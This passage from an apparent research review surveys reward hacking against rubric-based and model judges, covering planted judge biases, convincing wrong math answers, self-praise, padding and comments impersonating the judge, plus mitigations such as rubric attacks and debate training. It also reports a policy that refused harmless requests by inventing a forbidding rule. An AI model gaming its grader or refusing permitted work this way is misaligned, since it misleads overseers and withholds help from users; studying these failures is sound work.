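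Suppose a patient asks how to take her prescribed iron tablets. The untrained policy tells her to take them on an empty stomach and to avoid tea and coffee around that time. The trained policy adds that iron can cause constipation, that she should keep the tablets away from children, that dark stools mean the dose is too high, and that she should take the tablets with milk. The last two additions are wrong. Dark stools are a common and usually harmless effect of iron, and milk reduces its absorption. The invented rubric below puts 90 percent of its weight on presence.

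| Criterion | Weight | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says to take the tablets on an empty stomach | 5 | met | met |
| Says to avoid tea and coffee around the dose | 4 | met | met |
| Mentions that stools may turn dark | 4 | not met | met |
| Mentions constipation | 3 | not met | met |
| Says to keep the tablets away from children | 2 | not met | met |
| Contains no medically incorrect statement | 2 | met | not met |

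The reward rises from 11/20 (0.55) to 18/20 (0.90) even though the judge has made no mistakes. The last criterion would need a weight above 9, more than a third of the new total, for the untrained answer to score higher. Even then, a yes-or-no criterion penalizes only the first false claim, so the policy can add others without losing more reward.

The evidence for this mechanism is correlational. Mahmoud and colleagues followed the same prompts over eight checkpoints, because pooling different prompts would be misleading when hard prompts have both fewer met criteria and more errors. Answers that met more presence criteria also tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more claims (0.44) and more false claims (0.20). The correlation with the share of claims that were false was almost exactly zero, so these answers had more errors because they contained more claims, not because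 each claim was less reliable.

All of these quantities rose during training, so the correlations can't show that the presence criteria caused the longer answers. A proper test would be to train the same policy on rubrics that give more weight to absence criteria, which Mahmoud and colleagues list as a next step.

### Whether to trust judges without a rubric

A judge with no rubric can penalise faults that nobody anticipated, which is a good reason to consult one. All three panel members independently judged the longer answer to be worse. Their verdict deserves some weight because model judges tend to favour long answers.

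However, the prompt for these judges emphasized factual correctness and said that a long list with several errors should score below a shorter, fully accurate answer. It based the factual correctness score on the number of errors, with 7 for none, 5 for one or two, 3 for three or four, and 1 for five or more. An answer three times as long with the same error rate will therefore usually get a lower rating. In effect, these judges were using a short general rubric, and its items on conciseness and relevance both penalize padding. Medical experts did not compare the same pairs; they checked only the panel's verdicts on single criteria.

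The preference for the untrained model was also much weaker on HealthBench prompts. Among the 718 prompts where both methods gave a clear winner, the judges without a rubric chose the untrained model on 57 percent, and its overall rating was only 0.24 points higher. By HealthBench's own criteria, the trained policy was better. A simple explanation for the weaker preference is that answers to HealthBench prompts grew less, to 1.7 times their original length instead of 2.8. Mahmoud and colleagues connect it to HealthBench's better balance, with 22.5 percent of its weight on absence, but that can't explain the verdicts because these judges never saw the criteria and the policy hadn't trained on them.

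The answers clearly became less concise, and they probably make more false claims. Whether they became worse overall depends on how a reader weighs coverage against errors and length. The long answer is probably riskier for a patient who can't tell which claims are false than for a doctor looking for a checklist.

### Criteria that separate the best answers

No rubric can cover everything, so developers need to know which gaps to close first. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that errors among the highest-scoring answers do the most harm.

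Their argument starts from a known result about training with a KL penalty. If the penalty has strength β, the best policy gives an answer y a probability proportional to

π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β)

where π₀(y) is the answer's probability under the starting policy and r(y) is its proxy reward. Zhang and colleagues then replace rewards with ranks. An answer's true quality is its position among the starting policy's answers, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A faulty proxy puts the same answers in a different order. The KL divergence now depends only on β, which makes it possible to compare different faults at the same distance from the starting policy. The trained policy's average true rank is

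∫₀¹ q(u) e^(u/β) du / ∫₀¹ e^(u/β) du

where q(u) is the true rank of the answer that the proxy places at rank u. This average is also the policy's win rate, the chance that one of its answers is better than one from the starting policy.

The exponential concentrates the policy on the answers the proxy ranks highest. With β = 0.1, the policy draws 63 percent of its answers from the proxy's top tenth and less than 1 percent from the bottom half. The next table applies the formula to three proxies: a perfect one, one that reverses the order within the worse half of the answers, and one that reverses the order within the better half.

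| KL divergence | Perfect proxy | Worse half reversed | Better half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 nats | 81% | 79% | 63% |
| 1.30 nats | 90% | 90% | 60% |
| 2.00 nats | 95% | 95% | 55% |

Mistakes in the worse half soon stop mattering, but with mistakes in the better half, the win rate rises from 50 percent to about 63 percent and then falls back towards 50. The gold scores that Gao and colleagues measured with learned reward models rose and fell in much the same way.

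The formula assumes that answers with the same proxy score are equally good. A rubric that ignores false claims breaks this assumption, because it gives a sound answer and a misleading one the same score. The conclusion still mostly holds if q(u) stands for the average quality of the answers at each score. The outcome then depends on the average quality of the highest-scoring answers.

To make a rubric better at distinguishing between excellent answers, a developer needs such answers to compare, and the starting policy rarely writes any. Zhang and colleagues used answers from stronger models instead. Training a reward model on these answers can make the policy worse, because the reward model may learn to favor the stronger model's style. In their medical experiment, a policy trained with such a reward model scored 0.280 on HealthBench, compared with 0.304 when the reward model was trained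 on the starting policy's own answers. Rubrics are less vulnerable to this problem because style doesn't affect the score unless a criterion mentions it.

GPT-4.1 wrote a first rubric from the prompt alone. In each round of refinement, the researchers scored the available answers with the current rubric, showed GPT-4.1 the top two, and asked it to revise the rubric to better distinguish between good answers. One prompt described a girl with chills, double vision and a history of pain at the inner corner of the eye. Two answers diagnosed a blood clot in a large vein behind the eyes, and both scored 18 out of 20. The revised rubric also asked for urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, which only one answer mentioned. With this and other changes, the answers scored 25 and 22 out of 27.

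The researchers used these rubrics to train Qwen3-8B-Base, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. GPT-4.1 then compared the policy's answers with those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model.

| Answers used to refine the rubric | Win rate, medicine | HealthBench | Win rate, finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.7% | 0.300 | 37.2% |
| One pair from a good model | 22.4% | 0.291 | 39.1% |
| One pair from a stronger model | 26.5% | 0.316 | 42.2% |
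| Four pairs from the stronger model | 31.4% | 0.335 | 48.9% |
| Four pairs from a pool of 16 models | 34.4% | 0.351 | 49.6% |

In longer runs, policies trained on the initial rubrics or on rubrics refined with a single pair peaked early and then declined quickly. Policies trained on rubrics refined with four varied pairs declined only late in training. This is the most direct evidence that a better rubric can postpone overoptimization.

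Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 both to write the rubrics and to judge the comparisons behind the win rates, so that disagreement between two models wouldn't confound the results. The win rates therefore partly measure how well the policy learned GPT-4.1's preferences. The HealthBench gains are more convincing because physicians wrote HealthBench's criteria.

It is less clear that the gains come from greater accuracy on strong answers. On pairs of strong answers, the refined rubrics matched GPT-4.1's preference 47.9 percent of the time, up from 40.3 percent for the first rubrics, with ties counted as wrong. Rubrics refined with four pairs from a single model matched it more often, at 49.2 percent, but training with them produced a slightly worse policy.

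The method also does little to correct the imbalance between criteria that reward including something and criteria that penalize it. Only 6.6 percent of the revisions in medicine introduced a penalty or prohibition, and these came more often from comparing the weaker model's answers. When both answers are excellent, the most visible difference is often something one includes and the other leaves out. A criterion based on that difference gives the policy another incentive to write more.

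### Criteria against tricks, known and new

Another approach is to write criteria against tricks that policies have already used. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) reports that policies in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang and colleagues, 2025) learned to praise their own answers. An answer might claim that its advice was the most relevant, and the judge would often grade it as if that were true. Mahmoud and colleagues report that He and colleagues, in *AdvancedIF* (2025), had a similar problem with long self-evaluations and added criteria to counter it. Such criteria take little effort to write, and developers can reuse them for any prompt, but like Anthropic's rewritten principles, they cover only known faults.

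Rezaei and colleagues looked for new faults during training. At each step, the current policy and a *control policy* each answer the prompt eight times. The control is either the starting policy or the policy from the previous step. A separate model, o3-mini, compares the answers in pairs and writes new weighted criteria for differences that the rubric doesn't cover. After it removes duplicates, about eight criteria remain, and the researchers add them to the original rubric before computing the reward.

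They motivate this with a bound on the error in the training gradient. Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum over all the criteria that matter, but the rubric contains only some of them. The error is then at most G · W, where W is the total size of the missing weights and G is the typical size of the gradient of an answer's log probability. Adding a criterion reduces W only if it belongs in the true reward and has about the right weight.

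An example from Rezaei and colleagues shows how that can go wrong. A user asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric gives 9 points for saying that limewater turns milky. One answer adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, and another adds an unnecessary remark about the solubility of calcium carbonate. Both get full marks. Rezaei and colleagues present the claim about specificity as a good feature that the rubric overlooks, but the claim is false because sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky. A criterion based on this comparison would therefore reward an error.

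To test the method, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,500 general prompts with rubrics written by people. They also tried adding a fixed set of general criteria to every prompt, which is closer to anticipating tricks, and having o3-mini write new criteria from single answers. In the AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard benchmarks, a judge model compares a policy's answers with those of a fixed model. The length-controlled version of AlpacaEval corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers.

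| Rubric | Win rate, held-out prompts | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written only | 62.2% | 46.4% | 28.0% | 52.4% |
| With fixed general criteria | 59.1% | 44.4% | 30.3% | 53.8% |
| With criteria from single answers | 64.9% | 48.1% | 29.4% | 51.1% |
| With criteria from pairs, starting policy as control | 67.6% | 54.0% | 31.5% | 55.7% |
| With criteria from pairs, previous step as control | 68.2% | 55.0% | 30.4% | 56.5% |

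Comparing pairs of answers worked best. But the largest gain on AlpacaEval, 8.6 points, shrinks to 2.4 after correcting for length, so longer answers may account for much of it. A policy trained on expert science and mathematics prompts improved from 36.2 to 38.1 percent on GPQA-Diamond, or about four more correct answers out of 198.

The choice of control should matter for reward hacking. If a bad habit has already spread, the previous step's policy probably has it too, so comparing answers will give o3-mini no difference to write down. Answers from the starting policy should make the habit easier to detect. Using the starting policy as the control gave a length-controlled score 1.1 points higher, which fits this idea but is too small a difference to settle it. Rezaei and colleagues didn't compare the training judge's scores with a reference judge's during training, so their results show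 that the policies improved but not that exploitation decreased.

### Attacking the rubric before training

Comparing answers reveals a loophole only if one of the answers uses it. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) search for loopholes deliberately and repair them before training starts. In one of their examples, a rubric checks only whether an answer names Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks.

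The RubricArmor system alternates between attacking a rubric and repairing it. An attacking model uses the rubric to write an answer meant to meet every criterion while failing the task, along with a description of the answer's fault. The attack succeeds if the judge gives the answer full marks and a second model, which isn't given the rubric, confirms that the fault is real and serious. A repairing model then revises the rubric. The system keeps the revision only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewing model confirms that the other valid criteria are intact. The process ends after seven rounds, or earlier if three rounds in a row produce no accepted revision.

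Yang and colleagues first tested the rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs in which one answer was known to be better. Rubrics written directly from the prompt picked the better answer 70.1 percent of the time on average, compared with 74.0 percent for the method from *Chasing the Tail* and 77.1 percent for RubricArmor. The rubrics hardly grew, going from 4.4 to 4.7 criteria on average in one group of tests, so most repairs must have made existing criteria more precise.

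The attack seems to need both a written answer and deliberate faults. Accuracy was 71.7 percent when the attacker only described possible faults without writing an answer, and 72.8 percent when it wrote answers that met the rubric but had no deliberate faults. An actual bad answer lets the system check that a loophole exists before it changes anything.

The gains in training were smaller. The researchers generated rubrics for 2,000 user prompts and used them to train three small policies, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons on general benchmarks. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it scored slightly below the *Chasing the Tail* method on AlpacaEval (39.6 versus 40.0 percent) but above it after correction for length (33.6 versus 31.9). This suggests that its rubrics rewarded padding less. On a difficult part of HealthBench, the same policy averaged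 32.2 across five aspects of quality, compared with 28.9 before training and 30.8 with the best competing method.

Yang and colleagues call this indirect evidence against reward hacking, which is fair because they report only the final policies' scores. Their search for loopholes can also miss attacks, because it accepts one only if the bad answer gets full marks, while GRPO reinforces any answer that scores above its group's average. A misleading answer that meets nine criteria out of ten will be reinforced if the honest answers in its group meet six.

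When attacks stop succeeding, it means only that one model found no working attack within a few attempts. A policy in training writes many thousands of answers and may find an exploit that the attacker missed. The models that confirm faults and review repairs can also be wrong. In these experiments Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite filled every role except the judge, so a fault it consistently misses could survive every round. Because RubricArmor runs before training, a developer could still add criteria from live comparisons later, or randomly drop criteria during training as in *Rubric Dropout*, though dropping criteria can't supply a missing one.

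## When exploitation of a judge starts and how far it goes

In an ordinary training run, it is hard to tell when a policy begins to exploit its judge, because the judge has several biases, the answers may also be improving, and any reference judge has its own faults. For *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, researchers at Tsinghua and two other Chinese universities added a known bias to the reward so they could identify when the policy began to exploit it. They call the setup CHERRL (Controllable Hacking Environment for Rubric-based RL).

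### A planted bias

In CHERRL, the same model, Qwen3.5-27B, grades every answer twice. One grading applies the rubric and gives a *clean score* between 0 and 1. The other checks only whether the answer has a certain feature, such as praise for itself, and adds a bonus if it does:

proxy reward = clean score + 0.5 × b

where b is 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise. An answer with a clean score of 0.3 and the feature earns 0.8, which beats a plain answer with a clean score of 0.7. The clean score contains no bonus, but the model's natural biases still affect it. When two of the researchers graded a sample of answers by hand, their scores differed from the clean scores by 0.095 on average.

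The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on either HealthBench or VerInstruct, a set of instructions with constraints the answer must meet. Each run had one of four biases. The lexical bias rewarded certain words, such as "empower" on VerInstruct or a closing "feel free" on HealthBench. The tone bias rewarded good wishes and reassuring closing remarks. The self-praise bias rewarded answers that praised themselves, and the format bias rewarded a fixed structure, such as three parts.

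The *onset* of hacking is the first step at which the average gap between proxy reward and clean score reaches a threshold and the shortcut appears in a minimum share of the answers with a proxy reward of at least 0.99. Since the bonus is 0.5, a gap of 0.10 means that 20 percent of the answers earn it. The bonus also makes the second condition easier to meet, because it lifts answers with a clean score of only 0.49 to the 0.99 cutoff.

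Any single threshold would be arbitrary, so the researchers tried three gaps (0.08, 0.10 and 0.12) with four shares (15, 20, 25 and 30 percent). They took the most common result of the twelve combinations as the onset, and the earliest and latest results as its range. By this definition, the policy exploited the bias in six of the eight settings.

| Data | Bias | Onset (step) | Range | Odds ratio |
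|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Lexical | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | Lexical | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

The two exceptions were tone on VerInstruct and format on HealthBench, where the proxy reward and the clean score stayed close throughout training.

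### Why policies find some biases sooner

The researchers use *discoverability* to mean how soon a policy finds a bias, and they explain it by the odds ratio in the last column. To calculate this ratio, they took the answers from the first 60 steps, before any hacking had begun, and counted those with a clean score above 0.5 as successful. The ratio is the odds that a successful answer has the feature, divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one has it. For example, if 20 of 100 successful answers praise themselves and 30 of 100 unsuccessful ones do, the odds are 20/80 (0.25) and 30/70 (0.43), so the ratio is 0.58.

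A ratio above 1 means the feature tends to occur in good answers. Training for quality then makes the feature more common, which gives the policy more chances to receive the bonus. If the ratio is below 1, training for quality makes the feature rarer and delays its discovery.

Within each data set, the onsets follow this order exactly. But six runs are too few to rule out chance. Some other property of self-praise could also be responsible, since self-praise has the lowest ratio and the latest onset on each data set. The researchers also report that the relation held when they changed the size of the bonus, but their figures for the two settings they repeated don't support this.

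| Data and bias | Bonus | Onset (step) | Odds ratio | Steps for the shortcut to spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, lexical | 0.3 | 133 | 0.79 | 29 (from 20% to 60%) |
| HealthBench, lexical | 0.5 | 91 | 0.91 | 18 |
| HealthBench, lexical | 1.0 | 70 | 0.87 | 20 |
| VerInstruct, format | 0.3 | 316 | 0.88 | 140 (from 20% to 30%) |
| VerInstruct, format | 0.5 | 301 | 0.86 | 140 |
| VerInstruct, format | 1.0 | 262 | 0.95 | 143 |

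With bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0, the lexical bias has the lower odds ratio of the two biases, but the policy found it much earlier. The odds ratio does not predict when exploitation starts across tasks, though it may matter within one task.

The ratio also doesn't measure how common the feature is. It is 1 for a feature found in 2 of every 1,000 answers, whether good or bad, and also 1 for a feature found in half of them. How common the feature is matters because, under GRPO, a bonus has no effect when no answer in a group earns it. The researchers suspect that hacking didn't occur in two settings because the feature was too rare.

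### How quickly the shortcut spreads and what it costs

After onset, the shortcut usually spread fast, with its rate rising by at least 40 percent over the next 100 steps, but the format bias on VerInstruct spread more slowly. To find out why, the researchers explicitly asked the untrained policy to produce each feature, 300 times per bias. It produced the lexical feature every time, the tone in 98.7 percent of attempts and self-praise in 95 percent, but the required format in only 66 percent. They conclude that *exploitability*, the speed at which hacking grows once it begins, depends on how hard the feature is to write. This is plausible, but the evidence includes only one slow case.

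As the table shows, a larger bonus made exploitation start earlier but had little effect on how fast it grew. GRPO's normalization probably contributes to this, because it gives bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0 the same effect among answers with equal clean scores. A small bias in a judge can therefore do nearly as much harm as a large one, given somewhat more training.

The next table compares the trained policies on tests close to their training data. IFBench measures how well a model follows instructions.

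| Reward | IFBench, after VerInstruct | HealthBench, after HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| Clean score only | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| With lexical bias | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| With format bias | 27.3 | no onset |
| With tone bias | no onset | 43.2 |
| With self-praise bias | 23.7 | 36.1 |

On VerInstruct, each of the three biases left the policy worse at following instructions than before training. On HealthBench, the lexical and tone biases erased most of the improvement from training, and self-praise left the policy worse than when it started. The policies began exploiting self-praise last, yet it did the most damage, so a late onset doesn't mean the problem is mild.

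A general benchmark could have missed the damage. On Arena-Hard, the VerInstruct policy with the self-praise habit scored 10.5, compared with 10.3 for the untrained model and 8.5 for the cleanly trained policy. The researchers suspect that the benchmark's judge model rewards some of the same habits.

### Dating the onset from training logs

A developer has no clean score to check, so the CHERRL researchers built an agent that looks for hacking using only the training log, which contains the prompts, rubrics, answers and proxy rewards from each step. The agent compares early and late answers, guesses what the shortcut is, counts how often it occurs at steps in between, and narrows down when it took hold.

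The agent, running on Qwen3.5-plus, missed the six onsets by a total of 120 steps. The format run accounts for 82 of these, though the agent's estimate for that run still fell within the range. Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, missed by 198 to 420 steps, depending on the model behind it. Two simpler monitors, which read three answers at each of 16 evenly spaced steps, raised no alarm in three of the six runs. Each search by the specialised agent cost about five cents.

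All six logs contained hacking, so the test doesn't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm. The two settings without hacking could have been used to check this. The agent also had the complete log, in which the shortcut is obvious by the end, and catching a shortcut during training is harder. When running on a larger open model, the agent dated the start of self-praise on HealthBench to within one step but wrongly described it as a formatting template.

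### More convincing wrong answers

CHERRL's bonus is artificial, but real judges also have unintended weaknesses. Researchers can observe a policy exploiting them by using math problems with known answers. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each training question and judged them without seeing the correct answer. DPO then trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. After two rounds, the original model accepted 94 percent of the policy's answers to 1,319 test problems, up from 72 percent, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 20 percent.

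Accuracy was so low because Zhou had the policy answer in a short fixed format with its reasoning turned off. This left many wrong answers for the judge to accept. If a is the policy's accuracy, F the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and M the share of correct answers that it rejects, the judge's acceptance rate exceeds the accuracy by

gap = (1 − a)F − aM

Since F is at most 1, the gap can't exceed 1 − a. At 20 percent accuracy, the limit is 80 percentage points, and the policy's gap reached 74. When Zhou allowed reasoning, accuracy before training was between 76 and 88 percent, depending on the policy's size, and the gap after training was only 9 to 13 points. The formula can be used to bound how far exploitation goes, but not to predict how soon it starts.

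A control run confirms that the judge's reward caused the inflation. When the model was rewarded for correct answers instead, the judge's acceptance rate barely changed and accuracy rose by 3 points. The wrong answers also became more convincing to judges not used in training. Gemma-3-12B's acceptance rate for them rose from 76 to 92 percent, and Llama-3.1-8B's rose from 48 to 57 percent.

Whether exploitation starts depends partly on chance. Zhou repeated the experiment with a Gemma policy and five random seeds. In three runs, the judge's acceptance rate rose by 16 to 21 points without a gain in accuracy, and in the other two the acceptance rate didn't rise. A single run without exploitation is therefore weak evidence that a judge is safe to train against.

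The judge could solve 93 percent of the problems itself, so its errors did not come from an inability to do the math. When Zhou told it to recompute the solution and reject anything doubtful, it still accepted 72 percent of the wrong answers in a sample of 128 problems. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing, it accepted 1.2 percent. Zhou concludes that seeing a proposed answer anchors the judge.

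An even stricter version, in which the judge solved the problem without seeing the policy's answer, prevented the inflation when used as the training reward, but accuracy again stayed flat. These remedies need a short final answer to compare and a judge that can solve the problem. In a test on programming problems, writing a solution first improved a judge with 8 billion parameters but made one with 1.7 billion worse.

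### Twelve pairings of policy and judge

Zhou's policy started out as its own judge. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, used separate, fixed judges and varied the judge and the policy independently. The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, first trained on 2,000 worked GSM8K solutions. The judges were Qwen, Llama and OLMo models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Each judge read the problem and the proposed solution and had to answer yes or no to whether the final answer was correct. The reward was the judge's probability of answering "yes", rescaled. Training used GRPO for 150 to 250 steps without a KL penalty.

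With a Qwen judge of 3 billion parameters, the judge's acceptance of the 0.5B policy's answers to 200 test problems rose from 57 to 91 percent by step 150, while accuracy fell from 33 to 25 percent. One training problem involves three cities. Willowdale has 2,000 people, Roseville has 500 fewer than three times as many as Willowdale, and Sun City has 1,000 more than twice as many as Roseville. The correct answer is 12,000. At step 22, the policy's solution ran like this:

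| Step in the solution | Calculation given | Correct calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Population of Roseville (misnamed "Riceville") | 3 × 2,000 − 500 = 550 | 3 × 2,000 − 500 = 5,500 |
| Population of Sun City | 550 + 1,000 = 1,550 | 2 × 5,500 + 1,000 = 12,000 |

The solution is short and tidy, and it ends with the answer in the expected format. The judge scored it 0.68, well above the acceptance threshold of 0.24. Before training, the policy had given two other wrong answers to this problem, which scored 0.15 and 0.32, so one of them already passed. Training shifted the policy towards a kind of error that the judge had accepted from the start.

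An AI agent took 220 answers that had fooled the judges and sorted them by the first mistake in each. The mistake was a wrong setup of the problem in 127 answers, an arithmetic slip in 54, and a misread quantity in 28. None of the answers relied on special phrases to win the judge's approval. In most pairings, the answers that fooled the judge were also shorter than the wrong answers it rejected, so a filter for odd phrases or padding would have caught very little.

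Accuracy on the training samples would also have been misleading. In the same runs with the 3B judge, it rose from 24 percent to a peak of 39 percent. These samples contain randomly chosen words, while the test used the policy's most probable word at each point. By step 50, the samples had become more like the policy's most probable answers, which had hardly improved.

Wang also trained both policies with rewards based on the correct answers. The larger policy's accuracy rose by 5.4 points, so the judges' rewards were responsible for its failure to improve under them. The smaller policy made no clear gain even with correct rewards, so its lack of progress under the judges is not evidence against them. Its drop from 33 to 25 percent under the judges probably is, because its accuracy was still 32 percent after 150 steps with correct rewards.

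### Whether the gap or the judge sets the pace

Developers often plan to have an existing model judge its more capable successor. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied this situation at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* and write that reward hacking "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy". On this account, the capability gap between the two models determines how severe reward hacking becomes. Alternatively, the judge's own ability to tell right answers from wrong ones may matter most, however capable the policy is.

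If exploitation depends on the capability gap between the policy and the judge, a judge that works well today will become unsafe as policies improve, even if its accuracy stays the same. If it depends on the judge itself, developers can learn most of what they need by testing how well the judge separates correct answers from wrong ones.

Kenton and colleagues trained a policy of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. The policy started slightly below the judge's own accuracy on the problems and soon overtook it. The judge's reward kept rising while the policy's accuracy peaked and then fell. When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting it to fewer than fifty words, the policy exploited it faster. But weakening a judge both lowers its accuracy and widens the gap between it and the policy,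 so this result doesn't show which of the two explains the faster exploitation. The comparison of weak and strong rubric judges by Mahmoud and colleagues has the same ambiguity.

Wang's design can better distinguish between the accounts because it includes pairings in which the better judge has the smaller advantage over its policy. Wang measured a judge's discrimination by its *AUC*, the probability that it scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one, using answers the policy gave before training. The gap is the log odds of the AUC minus the log odds of the policy's accuracy, so a positive gap favours the judge. For the 3B judge and the 0.5B policy, it is ln(0.844/0.156) − ln(0.33/0.67), or 2.40.

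The depth of hacking is the rise in the share of wrong answers the judge accepts, divided by the largest rise possible. If the judge accepts a share F₀ of wrong answers at the start and F later, the depth is (F − F₀)/(1 − F₀). In the same pairing, F rose from 0.265 to about 0.86, so the depth was about 0.8. Onset is the first step at which the depth reaches 0.5 and is still at least 0.5 at the next measurement. Wang chose two comparisons before running the experiments with the 3B judge.

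| Comparison | Policy | Judge | AUC | Gap | Onset (step) | Depth, steps 101–150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5B | Qwen 3B | 0.844 | 2.40 | 26 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 1.5B | Qwen 7B | 0.873 | 1.49 | 90 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.5B | Qwen 1.5B | 0.740 | 1.76 | 19 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 1.5B | Qwen 3B | 0.808 | 0.99 | 37 | 0.65 |

In both comparisons, hacking started earlier and went further against the judge with the larger advantage (the first row), so a larger advantage did not protect the judge in either case. In the first comparison, hacking started 3.5 times sooner against that judge.

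Across all twelve pairings, depth had a rank correlation of −0.69 with AUC (95 percent interval −0.94 to −0.14), so judges that separated right from wrong better at the start were usually exploited less deeply. Depth's correlation with the gap was weaker, at −0.30, and could be zero. Wang does not claim to have settled the matter, since the difference between the two correlations could also be zero and the results for onset were less clear than those for depth. With only two policies, the gap is the judge's AUC in log odds minus one of two constants, so the gap and AUC largely move together.

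A judge's AUC also partly reflects the ability of the policy it grades. The 3B judge scored 0.844 on the smaller policy's answers and 0.808 on the larger one's. Only one judge was smaller than its policy. It had 0.6 billion parameters, solved 58.5 percent of the problems against the policy's 61 percent, and was exploited about as early and as far as the Qwen 1.5B judge was with the same policy. Because this judge and its policy were almost equally skilled, the result provides little evidence about judges that are clearly less capable than their policies, the case Kenton and colleagues have in mind.

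Zhou's results count against the ability gap between judge and policy as a full explanation. The judge could solve 93 percent of the problems and the policy only 20 percent, yet the policy still fooled it, because the judge didn't use its skill unless it had to commit to an answer. The gap therefore seems to be a poor guide to exploitation when the judge is clearly more capable. Neither experiment provides much evidence about judges that are far less capable than their policies.

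Judge size alone is also a poor guide to how far exploitation goes. Within each family, the larger judge was exploited less, but with the 0.5B policy, the final depth for judges of 7 or 8 billion parameters was 0.37 for Qwen, 0.67 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo. A developer choosing between them would do better to measure AUC on the policy's own answers. In a blind test on three judges, AUC correctly predicted the order of their depths, though a random guess would do so one time in six. All these judges answered with a single word, and judges that reason first may behave differently.

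### Adding a critic

Kenton and colleagues' remedy was to have the policy help the judge. In *debate training*, one model plays both a generator, which writes a solution, and a critic, which argues that the solution is wrong. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether the generator's final answer is correct. For example, if six of the eight votes favour the generator, it earns 0.75 and the critic earns 0.25. Training improves both roles at once, so the critic should get better at finding errors as the generator gets better at hiding them. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

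Validation accuracy peaked at 72.6 percent with the generator alone and then declined, while with debate it peaked at 74.7 percent and stayed near that level. Training directly on correct answers reached 77.3 percent, so debate closed about 45 percent of the gap. The stability matters more than the 2 extra points, because developers without correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

Without a critic, the generator learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or an opponent. When training was 30 percent complete, about 90 percent of its solutions contained such comments. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 to 500 words and became superficial. With a critic, these tricks did not become common, although the generator still skipped steps and sometimes declared a problem flawed. The critic pointed out real gaps but also quibbled over wording. Some critics were told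 to confirm correct solutions, but the reward for winning overrode this instruction.

To keep debate stable, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter of the single-player rate, and only half of each batch trained the generator's solutions. The debating policy was therefore under much less pressure at each step, which could by itself delay hacking. A single-player run at the lower learning rate would test this, but they don't describe one.

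Debate also helped a weakened judge. Its accuracy held up best when the generator could reply to the critic, less well with a critic alone, and worst with no critic. The reply brought accuracy almost to the level of ordinary debate with the normal judge, for which adding a reply made no difference. Yet the critic invented quotations and used capital letters for emphasis, and the generator answered in the same style. The judge probably made better decisions because the bluffs partly cancelled out, or because the exchange drew its attention to the mathematics.

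Debate can also fail because the critic becomes the one exploiting the judge. In early experiments without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was right. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that without such limits, debate training will probably end with the judge being hacked.

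None of the simpler changes clearly improved on the single generator. The policy exploited the judge faster when the judge chose between two solutions instead of grading one. When the generator had to write short numbered steps, accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster than it did for the single generator without them. Critics that did not learn along with the generator gave no clear benefit.

In a run on a fifth of the data, the policy's ability to convince the judge carried over well to new problems, but what it learned from correct answers carried over poorly. This suggests that hacking spreads easily because a trick that works on a judge tends to work on any question, whereas different kinds of problems require different mathematics.

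Even an honest critic has trouble persuading the judge. Kenton and colleagues trained a critic on solutions from a fixed generator, using the correct answers. The critic learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when that was its only task, but it improved slowly when it was rewarded for leading the judge to the right verdict. They suspect that the judge's votes were too noisy to learn from, or that the judge rarely changed its verdict.

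## Trained outputs that fool judges

In Zhou's and Wang's experiments, policies learned to write wrong solutions that at least looked like attempts at the problem. In other experiments, policies learned to produce outputs that few people would accept as an answer. One learned to announce a solution and then stop without giving one. Another learned to refuse harmless requests, invent a rule that forbade them and praise its own refusal.

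### A policy that stopped answering

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run that collapsed. The policy, Qwen2.5-7B, trained on 30,000 reasoning questions with known answers. The judge, the much larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, read the question, the policy's response and the reference answer, then decided whether the response matched the reference. This should be easier than judging without a reference, because the judge only has to compare two answers.

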